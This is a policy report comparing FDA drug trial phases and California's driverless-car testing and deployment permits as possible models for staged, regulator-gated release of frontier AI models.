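# Drug trial phases and driverless-car permits as models for releasing frontier AI

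## What it means to release a product in stages

A staged release gives a new product to a small number of people before everyone else. In the United States, a drug maker tests a new medicine on successive groups of people, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep it off the market if the results are poor. A company with driverless cars needs one permit from California to test them on public roads and another to deploy them. Companies that build the most capable AI models also tend to give a few people access first, but the company usually picks those people, sets the terms and decides when everyone else gets access. In 2026, the US government began to intervene.

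People have compared AI regulation to drug regulation for some time. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in 2017. In May 2026, a White House adviser spoke of releasing AI models once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) complained that the comparison had until then relied mostly on vague metaphors. A more precise comparison requires knowing what the drug regulator does.

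### Testing joined to a veto

The FDA's handling of new drugs is an example of approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell define this as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking a further step, then uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The step is often sale to the public, but it can come earlier, such as moving from a small trial to a larger one. Carpenter's *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier draft of the same argument, summarized the idea as "veto + experimentation".

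Aircraft are another example. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation of AI, is modeled mostly on the Federal Aviation Administration. An aircraft maker and the agency work out ground and flight tests for a prototype, and the maker may produce and sell the aircraft only after the agency is satisfied with the results.

The history of American drug law shows why a company's own tests do little unless someone outside the company can demand better ones before release. A 1906 statute let the federal government inspect drugs already on sale and remove bad ones, but gave it no power to require tests or stop a drug beforehand. In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates across the country.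 Nobody tested the liquid for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died.

In 1938, Congress began requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. The FDA had only 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress did not require clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety until 1962.

A duty to test a product is weak if the firm can sell it without finishing the tests. A firm can't sell a new drug until it completes the trials needed for approval, but the FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that the firm will carry out further studies afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 85 such promises for drugs approved in 2008, of which firms had fulfilled 26 five years later. Some studies take longer than five years for good reasons, so the figure doesn't prove bad faith.

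A veto without testing fails for a different reason. Many governments require a business to pay a fee or complete a form before it can sell something. Officials can refuse the application, but they learn almost nothing about the product, so they have no good basis for refusing.

Together, the two change the firm's incentives. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would have gathered for itself, so the firm does more testing, and does it the way the regulator prefers. The effect also carries over from one product to the next. Drug companies earn most from their newest medicines, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with large technology firms, which can treat fines as a routine annual expense.

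None of this proves that approval regulation is worth its cost. Carpenter and Ezell explicitly take no position on that question, even for medicines, and they note that most of the expense comes from the experiments the firm must run rather than from the regulator's decision.

### The parts of a stage

A stage is a period in which a limited set of people use a product, in limited conditions, to produce evidence. A gate is the decision between two stages about whether to continue, made by someone who can refuse. To compare a drug trial with a software preview, it helps to identify who chooses the users, conditions and evidence for each stage, and who makes the decision at each gate.

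Exposure is how many people, uses, miles or places the product reaches during the stage. The number of people alone can mislead, because a thousand people who use something every day give it many more chances to go wrong than a thousand who try it once. It also matters who those people are. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) mentions car crash tests built around dummies with male anatomy, which could help explain why men and women fare differently in real crashes.

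An endpoint is the outcome, chosen in advance, used to judge a trial. Massengill's laboratory in effect used flavour, appearance and fragrance as its endpoints, and the elixir passed on all three. An endpoint also needs a pass mark. If testers count injuries without first deciding how many are too many, almost any number can look acceptable afterwards, especially to a company that has already paid for advertising.

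The seller, a public agency or an outside firm has to compare the result with the required threshold. If an outside firm does it, its financial ties to the seller matter. Guha and colleagues borrow a rule from financial accounting under which an auditor counts as independent only if it receives nothing from the seller apart from the audit fee. A stricter version would not let the seller pay the auditor at all.

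The last part of a staged release is the response to a failure. The decider might refuse the next stage, ask for a redesign and a second trial, or allow the product only for some narrower use. If the problem appears after general release, the product has to be pulled back. The Federal Aviation Administration did this in 2024 when it grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX until inspectors had checked the aircraft. A recall depends on being able to find the product. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to track down the remaining 234 gallons of elixir, but this came too late for the people who had already swallowed it.

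### What approval regulation is not

Governments have other ways of dealing with risky products, and proposals for AI often run them together.

A government can license the firm or the person instead of approving each product. A lawyer has to study, apply, pay a fee and pass a character check, but can then take on new cases without asking permission. A 2023 Senate bill from Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have applied something similar to AI by requiring dominant online platforms to hold a licence to operate. A company with such a licence could release a new model that no official had tested.

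However, what officials do is a better guide to the type of regulation than whether the statute calls it a "licence". An American company also needs a "license" to sell a vaccine, but this is approval regulation, because the company must submit its clinical studies and wait for the FDA to review them. Pesticide "registration" is more or less approval regulation too, since the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before agreeing to register it.

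Certifying conformity means checking a product against a written standard. The EU AI Act provides for such checks on high-risk AI systems, which are permitted but face the Act's strictest rules because of their purpose or the product they belong to. The Act relies on standards from two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. This comes close to approval regulation, because the check happens before the system goes into use. But checking against a standard only catches problems that its drafters thought of, whereas a regulator who sees something odd in a trial can ask for another.

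Compulsory disclosure is a still weaker requirement. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report some of their test results to the government, but it did not make release depend on the government's approval. Guha and colleagues explain that politicians like this approach because people who disagree about whether the police should use facial recognition may well agree that the police should say when they use it.

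Auditing adds someone to check the product. New York City requires bias audits of AI tools used in hiring. The city twice delayed enforcement while employers and others asked what the audits had to cover, before settling on figures such as an "impact ratio" by sex and by race or ethnicity. An audit can provide good evidence for deciding whether a product moves to the next stage, but it only produces a report if no such decision depends on it.

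Liability applies after harm has occurred. It can operate alongside regulatory approval, since a patient injured by careless prescribing can sue the doctor even though the FDA approved the drug. The threat of a lawsuit gives people a reason to be careful, though a weaker one if the damage could exceed what the defendant can pay.

### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about biology, though its developer didn't build it specifically for any of those jobs. Training produces an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. The weights are effectively a single computer file, and anyone who gets a copy is in roughly the same position as if they had trained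 the model, without having paid for the training.

A model's first users are normally the developer's own staff. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, and a rule that applies only at public release would not cover this internal use. A drug that a company has abandoned threatens hardly anyone, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, but a thief who copied the weights of an unreleased model could use it. *Certified Safe* therefore places its first gate before training begins.

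Next, a developer may grant limited access to selected outsiders. This report calls a limited release a preview if the developer chooses its users, length and conditions. One example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), a notice from Amazon's cloud-computing business, only organisations on an initial allow-list could use the model on Bedrock, with priority for companies critical to the internet and for maintainers of open-source software. The stated purpose was to give defenders time to strengthen their code. That is a sensible reason for going slowly, but it differs from the purpose of a trial, which is to find out whether the model should go on general release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page also records that the programme was extended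 to about 150 more organisations.

General access usually comes through an app or an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or switch the service off. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to general access in June 2026, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions. Less than three months earlier, the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of that class. The new safeguards may have fully justified the change, but Anthropic made that judgment itself.

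A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download. People with suitable computers can then run the model and alter it, including its safeguards. It is then very hard to limit a stage to 1,000 users, or to withdraw the model after a bad result, because people can keep and share copies.

### The same thousand users

Suppose a company has invented a robot lawnmower and wants to try it in 1,000 gardens.

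A company with a new lawn mower could run a preview by asking its most enthusiastic customers, most of whom have flat lawns and good fences, to try it and send in comments. Suppose that after two months the mowers have cut four people badly enough to need a doctor. The company might redesign the blade guard, or it might decide that four injuries are few enough and start selling. It may well act responsibly, since it knows the mower better than anyone and has a reputation to lose. But nobody can show that the mower failed the preview, because nobody defined failure beforehand.

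Now suppose the law requires a regulated stage. Before the first mower leaves the factory, the company and a safety agency write down that the 1,000 gardens must include slopes, dogs and small children, and that the trial will last a whole summer. The endpoint is any injury that needs a doctor, and the mower fails if there are three or more. As before, there are four, so the agency refuses general sale and the company has to fix the guard and try again. The company may object, perhaps rightly, that the limit was arbitrary and that old-fashioned mowers do worse. A fixed pass mark stops the seller from explaining away a bad result, but it will sometimes hold back a product that should have been approved.

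Both versions admit 1,000 users, but only the regulated stage has a standard set in advance and someone other than the seller to decide whether the product meets it. A regulated stage needs both, because a company can publish its own limit and still judge for itself whether it has kept to it, and a government can hold a product back without saying what would satisfy it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the US government for this in July 2026, saying that nobody knew what had made new AI models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

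The lawnmower is an easy case because it does one job, the injuries it causes are simple to count, and the agency knows where all 1,000 machines are. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation of drugs depends on similar conditions, which frontier AI may not yet meet. Could a regulated stage still replace the preview for a frontier model?

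## How drug trial phases work

Drug trials come in numbered phases. For most of a drug's development, the company decides whether to continue from one phase to the next, though the FDA can stop it. The company needs the FDA's approval only at the end, before it can sell the drug.

Suppose a company has made a pill that might help people with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly.

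### Before the first human dose

The company first tests the pill on cells and animals to learn which doses are harmful and which organs they damage. It then sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results, details of how the company makes the pill, and a protocol, or detailed plan, for the first trial in people.

The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way. The FDA can impose a hold without proving that the pill is dangerous if it has too little information to judge the risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification*, a hold on a running trial stops recruitment, and patients already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their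 own safety. The FDA can also terminate the application, and the company must then end every trial under it, according to *Termination* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

This control over trials dates from the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. The FDA did not approve it at the time, but while the American firm Richardson-Merrell waited for a decision, it gave the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use, and they passed it on to roughly 20,000 patients. Many of the doctors kept no proper records. The law allowed the company to choose the doctors and set the terms, so this was in effect a preview. After 1962, a company had to submit its plans to the FDA before giving an experimental drug to people.

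### The first volunteers

Phase I is the drug's first use in humans. According to eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, it generally involves 20 to 80 people, either patients or healthy volunteers. Researchers study how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug, and what side effects appear as the dose rises. For the heart pill, a few healthy volunteers might take a very small dose, and the next group would take a larger one only after researchers had checked on the first group. The main endpoint is usually safety, often the highest dose that people can tolerate. Cancer drugs are commonly too toxic for healthy people, so patients take them from the start.

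Keeping the group small limits how many people a bad drug can hurt, but it doesn't protect the people in the group. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Two others received a placebo. The dose was 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours, the six men's immune systems were attacking their bodies, and all six needed intensive care for organ failure. They survived, though one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

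The British regulator had approved the trial, and its investigators found no contamination or dosing error that could explain the reaction. The animal tests had failed to predict it, and scientists later traced the difference between humans and the monkeys to immune cells that carry the antibody's target only in humans.

The trial's small size limited the harm to six people, but even a small stage can expose participants too quickly for anyone to learn from the first one. Staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, and the first symptoms took about an hour to appear, so all six had received the drug before anyone knew something was wrong. Had staff waited a day after the first man, they would probably have injured only him. An expert group set up by the British government recommended this kind of gap for risky new drugs, along with basing starting doses on the smallest amount likely to have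 any effect in humans.

### Finding out whether the drug works

Phase II tests the drug in people who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred. Researchers look for signs that the drug works against that disease and for common short-term side effects. They might give the heart pill to 200 patients at several doses, with a change in a blood chemical that rises when the heart is under strain as the endpoint. This change is quick to measure and helps the company choose a dose, but patients don't care about the chemical for its own sake.

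Phase III trials test whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks and provide the information needed to write instructions for doctors. They usually involve several hundred to several thousand people. The heart pill's endpoint would now be an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as deaths and hospital admissions over two years. FDA staff and the manufacturer agree on the endpoints, as the AI Now Institute describes, so the company can't see the results and then pick the measure that came out best.

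The phases can overlap, and there is normally no vote or certificate between them. After Phase I, the company decides whether the drug deserves more money. If so, it sends the FDA a protocol for the next trial, which an ethics board must also approve. The FDA can put the trial on hold, and in Phases II and III it can do so solely because the design clearly can't answer the trial's question. The company can ignore the FDA's nonbinding advice, but this is very risky because the same agency will judge the final application several years later.

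Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA sees trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though not in the same detail. So the company has a good deal of discretion during the phases, but the FDA can follow its decisions and overrule them.

### Protections inside a trial

Before anyone takes the heart pill, researchers must get their informed consent, which means explaining the trial's purpose, the foreseeable risks and the alternatives, and telling them that they can leave at any time. An ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board, checks the consent form and the trial plan. It needs at least five members, including someone whose main interests aren't scientific and someone with no other connection to the institution. The board can refuse a trial or stop one. Companies often pay commercial boards to do this work, so these boards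 are only partly independent of the companies whose trials they review.

Trials protect participants through consent and ethics review, and use control groups and randomisation to show whether a drug works. Some people with heart failure will die during a two-year trial whatever pill they take, so the number of deaths among those on the new drug is not enough to show whether it helps. Researchers therefore compare them with a control group, who take a placebo or the standard treatment. Patients are assigned to the groups at random, because doctors might otherwise give the new drug to their fitter patients and make it look better than it is. In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking what, so that their hopes for the drug don't bias the results.

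Because of that secrecy, the doctors treating the patients can't see whether one group is dying faster. Large trials often have a data monitoring board, made up of a few outside doctors and statisticians who see each group's results while the trial is running. The board can advise the company to stop the trial because the drug is doing harm, because it is working so well that the control group should get it too, or because the trial has no realistic chance of showing anything. The company makes the formal decision, but would find it hard to justify ignoring the board's advice.

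The board needs stopping rules, agreed beforehand, because checking the results repeatedly makes a false finding more likely. Trials conventionally accept a result if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. If a board checks a useless drug five times, at even intervals, and applies the 5% threshold each time, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a false difference at least once. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, makes the early checks far harder to pass. With five checks, the first requires a result that chance would produce in about one in 200,000 trials, and the last requires a result that chance would produce in about 4% of trials. This keeps the overall risk of a false finding at 5%. Boards often use a looser rule for harm, since protecting people requires less certainty than declaring a success.

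### The marketing application

If Phase III goes well, the company sends the FDA a marketing application with the results of its human and animal tests and details of its manufacturing. FDA scientists analyse the data themselves and may ask a panel of outside experts for advice. They can approve the drug for a stated use or send back a list of problems, but the drug is not automatically approved if the FDA doesn't respond.

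Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, which restarted the clock. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval and "adequate and well-controlled" studies of whether a drug worked.

For decades the FDA usually took that phrase to mean at least two trials. At the conventional threshold, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in two independent trials. A second trial can also expose a fault in how researchers ran the first, which even a very strong statistical result from a single trial would not reveal.

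The standard has since loosened. In 1997 Congress let the FDA accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, as the consumer group Public Citizen notes. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that the average number of trials behind each new drug fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024. By 2024, 69.4% of approvals relied on a single trial.

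In February 2026 the FDA's leaders made one trial the default. They argued that modern methods let the agency and companies focus on one high-quality trial, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The FDA issued draft guidance in June. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the agency will consider how persuasive the one trial is, how serious the disease is, and whether a second trial would be ethical and practical.

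There is a reasonable case for accepting fewer trials, since one large, careful trial can be more informative than two small ones. But the FDA has the same legal power to reject drugs as it had in 2016, and companies now typically win approval with less than half as many trials, so the power to reject does not by itself determine how much evidence a regulator will demand.

### How many drugs get through

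*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) uses a commercial database of 10,954 development programmes to estimate how many passed each step between 2014 and 2023. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a company that also tests its heart pill for kidney disease has two programmes.

| Step | Share passing | Programmes left out of 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
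| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
| Marketing application | 91.8% | 67 |

The overall success rate is 6.7% (0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918). Earlier versions of this estimate were 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. The decline may have paused. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found that success rates across the industry were unchanged from the year before.

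Of the 933 programmes that fail, only about six fail at the FDA's final decision. But the veto also affects earlier decisions, because companies abandon drugs that they expect the FDA to refuse and design trials to satisfy it. A low refusal rate is what one would expect if everyone knew the standard in advance or if the regulator were lenient, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the veto matters.

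Not all of the other 927 programmes involved bad drugs. Chancellor says that poor market prospects are a leading reason for dropping a drug. Phase I success also fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now check for signs of effectiveness in that phase as well as safety. The earlier check is a big improvement because companies can drop a weak drug after testing it on 50 volunteers instead of 5,000 patients.

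The overall success rate depends heavily on what one counts. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, followed 2,092 active ingredients at 18 large firms from 2006 to 2022, a period in which the FDA approved 274 new drugs. The firms' average success rate was 14.3%, about double Chancellor's figure. They counted an ingredient as a success once it won its first approval, even if trials for other diseases failed. They also left out the small biotech firms that appear in most other estimates and avoided multiplying the rates for separate phases, a method that can mislead when a drug skips a phase or combines two.

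### Approval before the final answer

Waiting for deaths or hospital admissions takes years, and some patients can't wait that long. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains that since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint and run a confirmatory trial afterwards. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that should predict the outcome patients care about. For example, tumour shrinkage can stand in for longer survival.

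Some surrogates work very well. The amount of HIV in the blood predicts illness and death closely enough that using it as a surrogate brought effective drugs to patients years sooner. Other surrogates have failed badly. In the 1980s doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signalled a higher risk of sudden death, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran a randomised trial, two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The monitoring board stopped that part of the trial early. Without a control group, each death would have looked like an ordinary death from heart disease.

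Accelerated approval can also be slow to reverse. The FDA granted it to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Results from the confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, showed that the drug didn't work. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the company contested this and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A 2022 law lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. This should produce results sooner, but companies can still contest a withdrawal.

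Very ill patients can sometimes get a drug before it is approved. Under expanded access, a doctor can ask the FDA for permission to give an experimental drug to a patient who has a serious disease, has no satisfactory alternative and cannot join a trial. The company has to agree to supply it. The FDA allows almost all such requests, but it can refuse if supplying the drug this way would interfere with the trials. The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients with life-threatening diseases get a drug without the FDA's permission if the drug has completed a Phase I trial and the company is willing to supply it.

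Expanded access is meant to treat the patient, and doctors learn little from it about whether the drug works because there is no control group. Claude Mythos Preview went first to organisations that needed to defend important software, a release that resembles expanded access more than Phase II. Drug regulators allow both, but they don't let a company substitute expanded access for Phase II.

### Phase IV and the studies that don't get finished

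Phase IV covers studies of a drug already on sale. Doctors and companies also report suspected side effects to the FDA, which searches health records for patterns. The FDA can require new warnings, order further studies or seek to take the drug off the market. Trials before approval are too small to catch every rare harm, and they can also miss a fairly common one, as happened with rofecoxib.

Merck began selling rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach. In a 2000 trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis, those taking rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so researchers couldn't tell whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Researchers got the answer in 2004 from a trial designed to test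 whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. Of 1,287 people taking the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that September, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

Side-effect reports were poorly suited to finding this harm. Many older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who sees one has no particular reason to blame a painkiller. Proving the harm required a control group, and the proof came five years after the drug went on general sale, because Merck happened to be running a suitable trial for another purpose.

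Studies that the FDA asks for when it approves a drug are supposed to make finding the drug's risks less a matter of luck, but companies often don't finish them on time. *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) examined the 20 drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. By 2013, companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 studies the FDA had asked for and submitted another eight for review. In the meantime, five of the 20 drugs had received a new or stronger version of the FDA's most serious warning. The drugs that got expedited review had been tested for effectiveness in a median of only 104 patients, against 580 for the rest, so the unfinished studies mattered most for the drugs with the least earlier evidence.

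Newer figures are somewhat better. According to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, the agency imposed 316 study requirements in the 2018 fiscal year. By September 2024, companies had fulfilled 112 (35%) and were behind schedule on 75. The FDA had released companies from another 64, for instance because a study was no longer feasible. Across all years, 30% of open requirements were behind schedule.

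Maximilian Siebert and colleagues found a much more encouraging result. Companies had completed 76 of the 88 postmarketing trials they studied by the end of 2023, according to *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026). But those 88 trials come from eight years of approvals, while the FDA imposes about 300 postmarketing requirements a year, so the study covered a small part of what companies are required to do.

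The FDA's figures also show that lateness varies by type of study. About 41% of the open requirements for studies in children were late, compared with 25% of those concerning safety risks and 17% of those attached to accelerated approvals. Studies in children are often hard to recruit for. *Study finds a majority of new drug approvals subject to PREA requirements* (Craven, 2024) reports that more than half of the drugs with a requirement for studies in children still had studies running after a median of 5.6 years. Companies with accelerated approvals also have a stronger reason to hurry, because the FDA can withdraw an approval if the company does not carry out the confirmatory trial with due diligence.

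## California's testing and deployment permits for driverless cars

A drug company can usually begin its next trial unless the FDA stops it, but a driverless-car company needs a new permit from California before each stage. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing cars with a person in the driver's seat, a second for testing them with nobody there, and a third for deployment, which means operating them on public roads outside a testing programme.

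The DMV adopted the current rules on 28 April 2026. Companies can now also apply to test and deploy self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which California previously prohibited (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

The permits don't apply to cars that steer and brake by themselves while a driver constantly watches the road, so companies have a reason to classify their cars that way. Uber did so in December 2016, when it put self-driving cars on San Francisco streets without a permit, arguing that it didn't need one because an employee was supervising each car. The DMV revoked the registrations of the 16 cars within about a week, and Uber moved its testing to Arizona, which required no such permit. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian there in March 2018. The DMV can now use any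 relevant information, including demonstrations and press reports, to decide whether a vehicle needs a permit.

### Three permits

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test its cars in controlled conditions that imitate the intended roads before testing them on public ones. The company also needs $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. A drivered testing permit requires a trained test driver behind the wheel, ready to take over. Test drivers must not have caused an injury crash in the previous three years or been convicted of drink-driving in the previous ten.

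Before applying for a driverless testing permit, a company must complete 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with test drivers. These miles must cover the car's whole operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, hours, weather and places the company designed its driving system to handle. Once the driver's seat is empty, staff must monitor the car remotely, and police and firefighters must be able to contact those staff within 30 seconds.

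A driverless car then needs another 50,000 miles of testing without a driver before the company can apply to deploy it.

| | Drivered testing | Driverless testing | Deployment without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test miles needed first, cars | None on public roads | 50,000 with a driver | Another 50,000 without a driver |
| Test miles needed first, heavy trucks | None on public roads | 500,000 with a driver | Another 500,000 without a driver |
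| Paid passenger rides | No | No | Yes, with a separate state permit |
| Length of permit | Two years | Two years | Until the DMV suspends or revokes it, or the company gives it up |

Truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 test miles outside California if they send the DMV the same reports on that testing. The other 100,000 miles must be on the kind of California roads where the trucks will operate.

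The 50,000-mile minimum for cars is not very demanding. Twenty cars driving 100 miles a day would reach it in 25 days, and an average American driver covers that distance in about four years. Reaching the minimum only entitles the company to apply for the permit, and to get it, the company also has to persuade the DMV that the car is safe enough.

### How the DMV decides

The company relies mainly on its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. For example, the claim that a car won't drive into roadworks might rest on tests showing that it recognises traffic cones, a way for it to stop safely if it fails to recognise them, and a procedure for remote staff to follow when the car contacts them for help.

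The safety case must cover "functional safety", which concerns faults such as a broken camera, and "safety of the intended function", which concerns hazards that arise when every part works as designed. For example, the software might mistake a line of cones for litter even though the camera is working. The company must also address AI safety, cybersecurity and how it runs its fleet.

The company gives the DMV a "comprehensive description" of its safety case and the evidence for it. The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts. This review is less thorough than a drug review, in which FDA scientists reanalyse the trial data themselves, and it relies more on the company's account of its own tests.

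California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the DMV to approve a complete application if the company has done enough testing to satisfy the DMV that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". Unlike a drug company, which must show that its drug works, the company doesn't have to show that its car provides any benefit. It also doesn't have to show that the car is safer than a human driver, although the DMV could presumably consider that when deciding what risk is unreasonable.

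The deployment rules specify the minimum test miles and the kinds of evidence required, but they set no maximum crash rate and leave the pass mark to the DMV's judgment. This is defensible, since a single limit would suit neither a slow delivery vehicle on local streets nor a taxi on a freeway. But without a limit, a company can complete the required miles without knowing what result would count as a failure, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the DMV has been too lenient.

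During testing, companies also send the DMV monthly reports on miles driven, system failures, cars that get stuck in traffic lanes, and hard braking. They must report hard braking when a car loses about 7 mph or more in a sharp stop on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. These events are much more common than crashes, so they can reveal a problem earlier. After deployment, companies report mileage and stuck cars quarterly, and the rules no longer require regular hard-braking reports. Companies must still report crashes. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a formal notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

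### Seven changes that need approval

A deployment permit covers particular vehicles in particular conditions. Under section 228.12(b), a company must submit an amended application before it does any of the following:

1. changes the car's level of automation, for example from one that needs a person ready to take over to one that doesn't;
2. adds a new type of road;
3. raises the top speed by more than 15 mph;
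4. adds a new geographic area;
5. removes a restriction or difficult condition listed on the permit, such as heavy rain;
6. adds a different make or model of vehicle;
7. changes the permitted days or hours.

The company can't deploy the change until the DMV approves it. For example, a robotaxi company that has deployed only on city streets needs approval before it can start using freeways. The company must submit an updated safety case and, for an ordinary car, complete 25,000 test miles across the intended operational design domain. It must also certify that its cars are incapable of driving themselves outside the approved domain.

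The list doesn't include software updates, so the permit mainly controls where and how a car drives, and the company can replace much of the driving software without a new application. Several other rules limit this freedom. When a company registers a test vehicle, it must tell the DMV which version of the driving software the vehicle runs. But this rule only requires disclosure, and the list of changes that need approval under a driverless testing permit doesn't mention software either. The rules also don't require the same version to drive all 50,000 test miles.

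The DMV can immediately suspend a deployment permit if the company adds "autonomous vehicle functions" that it didn't disclose in its application. An update that improves how the car recognises cones would probably be allowed, while one that gives it a new ability might not be. The rules don't define "functions", so the exact boundary is unclear. After an incident, the DMV can ask which software version the car was running.

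The rules even require a company to promise that it will update its driving system when necessary to improve safety and to keep up with changes in traffic law. If every update required another 25,000 miles of testing and a new application, cars with a known fault could stay on the road for weeks while the company waited for permission to fix them. But an update can also make a car worse, and the company usually decides for itself whether the new version is ready.

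### Restricting or suspending a permit

The DMV can restrict a company's driverless service without shutting it down. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, exclude certain roads or weather, shorten the operating hours, or require a person in the car again. This lets it deal with a problem on freeways, for example, while the service continues in places where it works well.

The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice before restricting, suspending or revoking a deployment permit, or 15 days before suspending or revoking a testing permit. It can act at once if there is an "imminent hazard", defined as a substantial likelihood that someone could suffer a severe injury before an investigation is finished, so it doesn't have to wait for an injury or a full explanation of what went wrong. It can also suspend a deployment permit immediately if the company has misrepresented safety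 information, or if its cars are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. A suspension over a recall can cover only the recalled cars.

A company has five days to request a hearing to challenge an immediate restriction or suspension of its deployment permit. The DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request, and the order remains in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or an employee the director appoints, decides the outcome, so the first appeal is to the same department that issued the order.

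The company can also ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. If the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction.

### Permission to carry passengers and charge fares

To run a taxi service, a company needs a passenger permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in addition to its DMV permit. The CPUC also regulates limousines and ride-hailing companies such as Uber. A company that only delivers groceries doesn't need a CPUC permit.

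The CPUC set up two pilot programmes in 2018, one for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without. Companies in these programmes can carry members of the public but can't charge them. In 2020 the CPUC added two deployment programmes, also with and without a driver, that allow fares. Companies in the pilots need a DMV testing permit, and those charging fares need a DMV deployment permit. For driverless service, the CPUC also reviews a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders get help without a driver.

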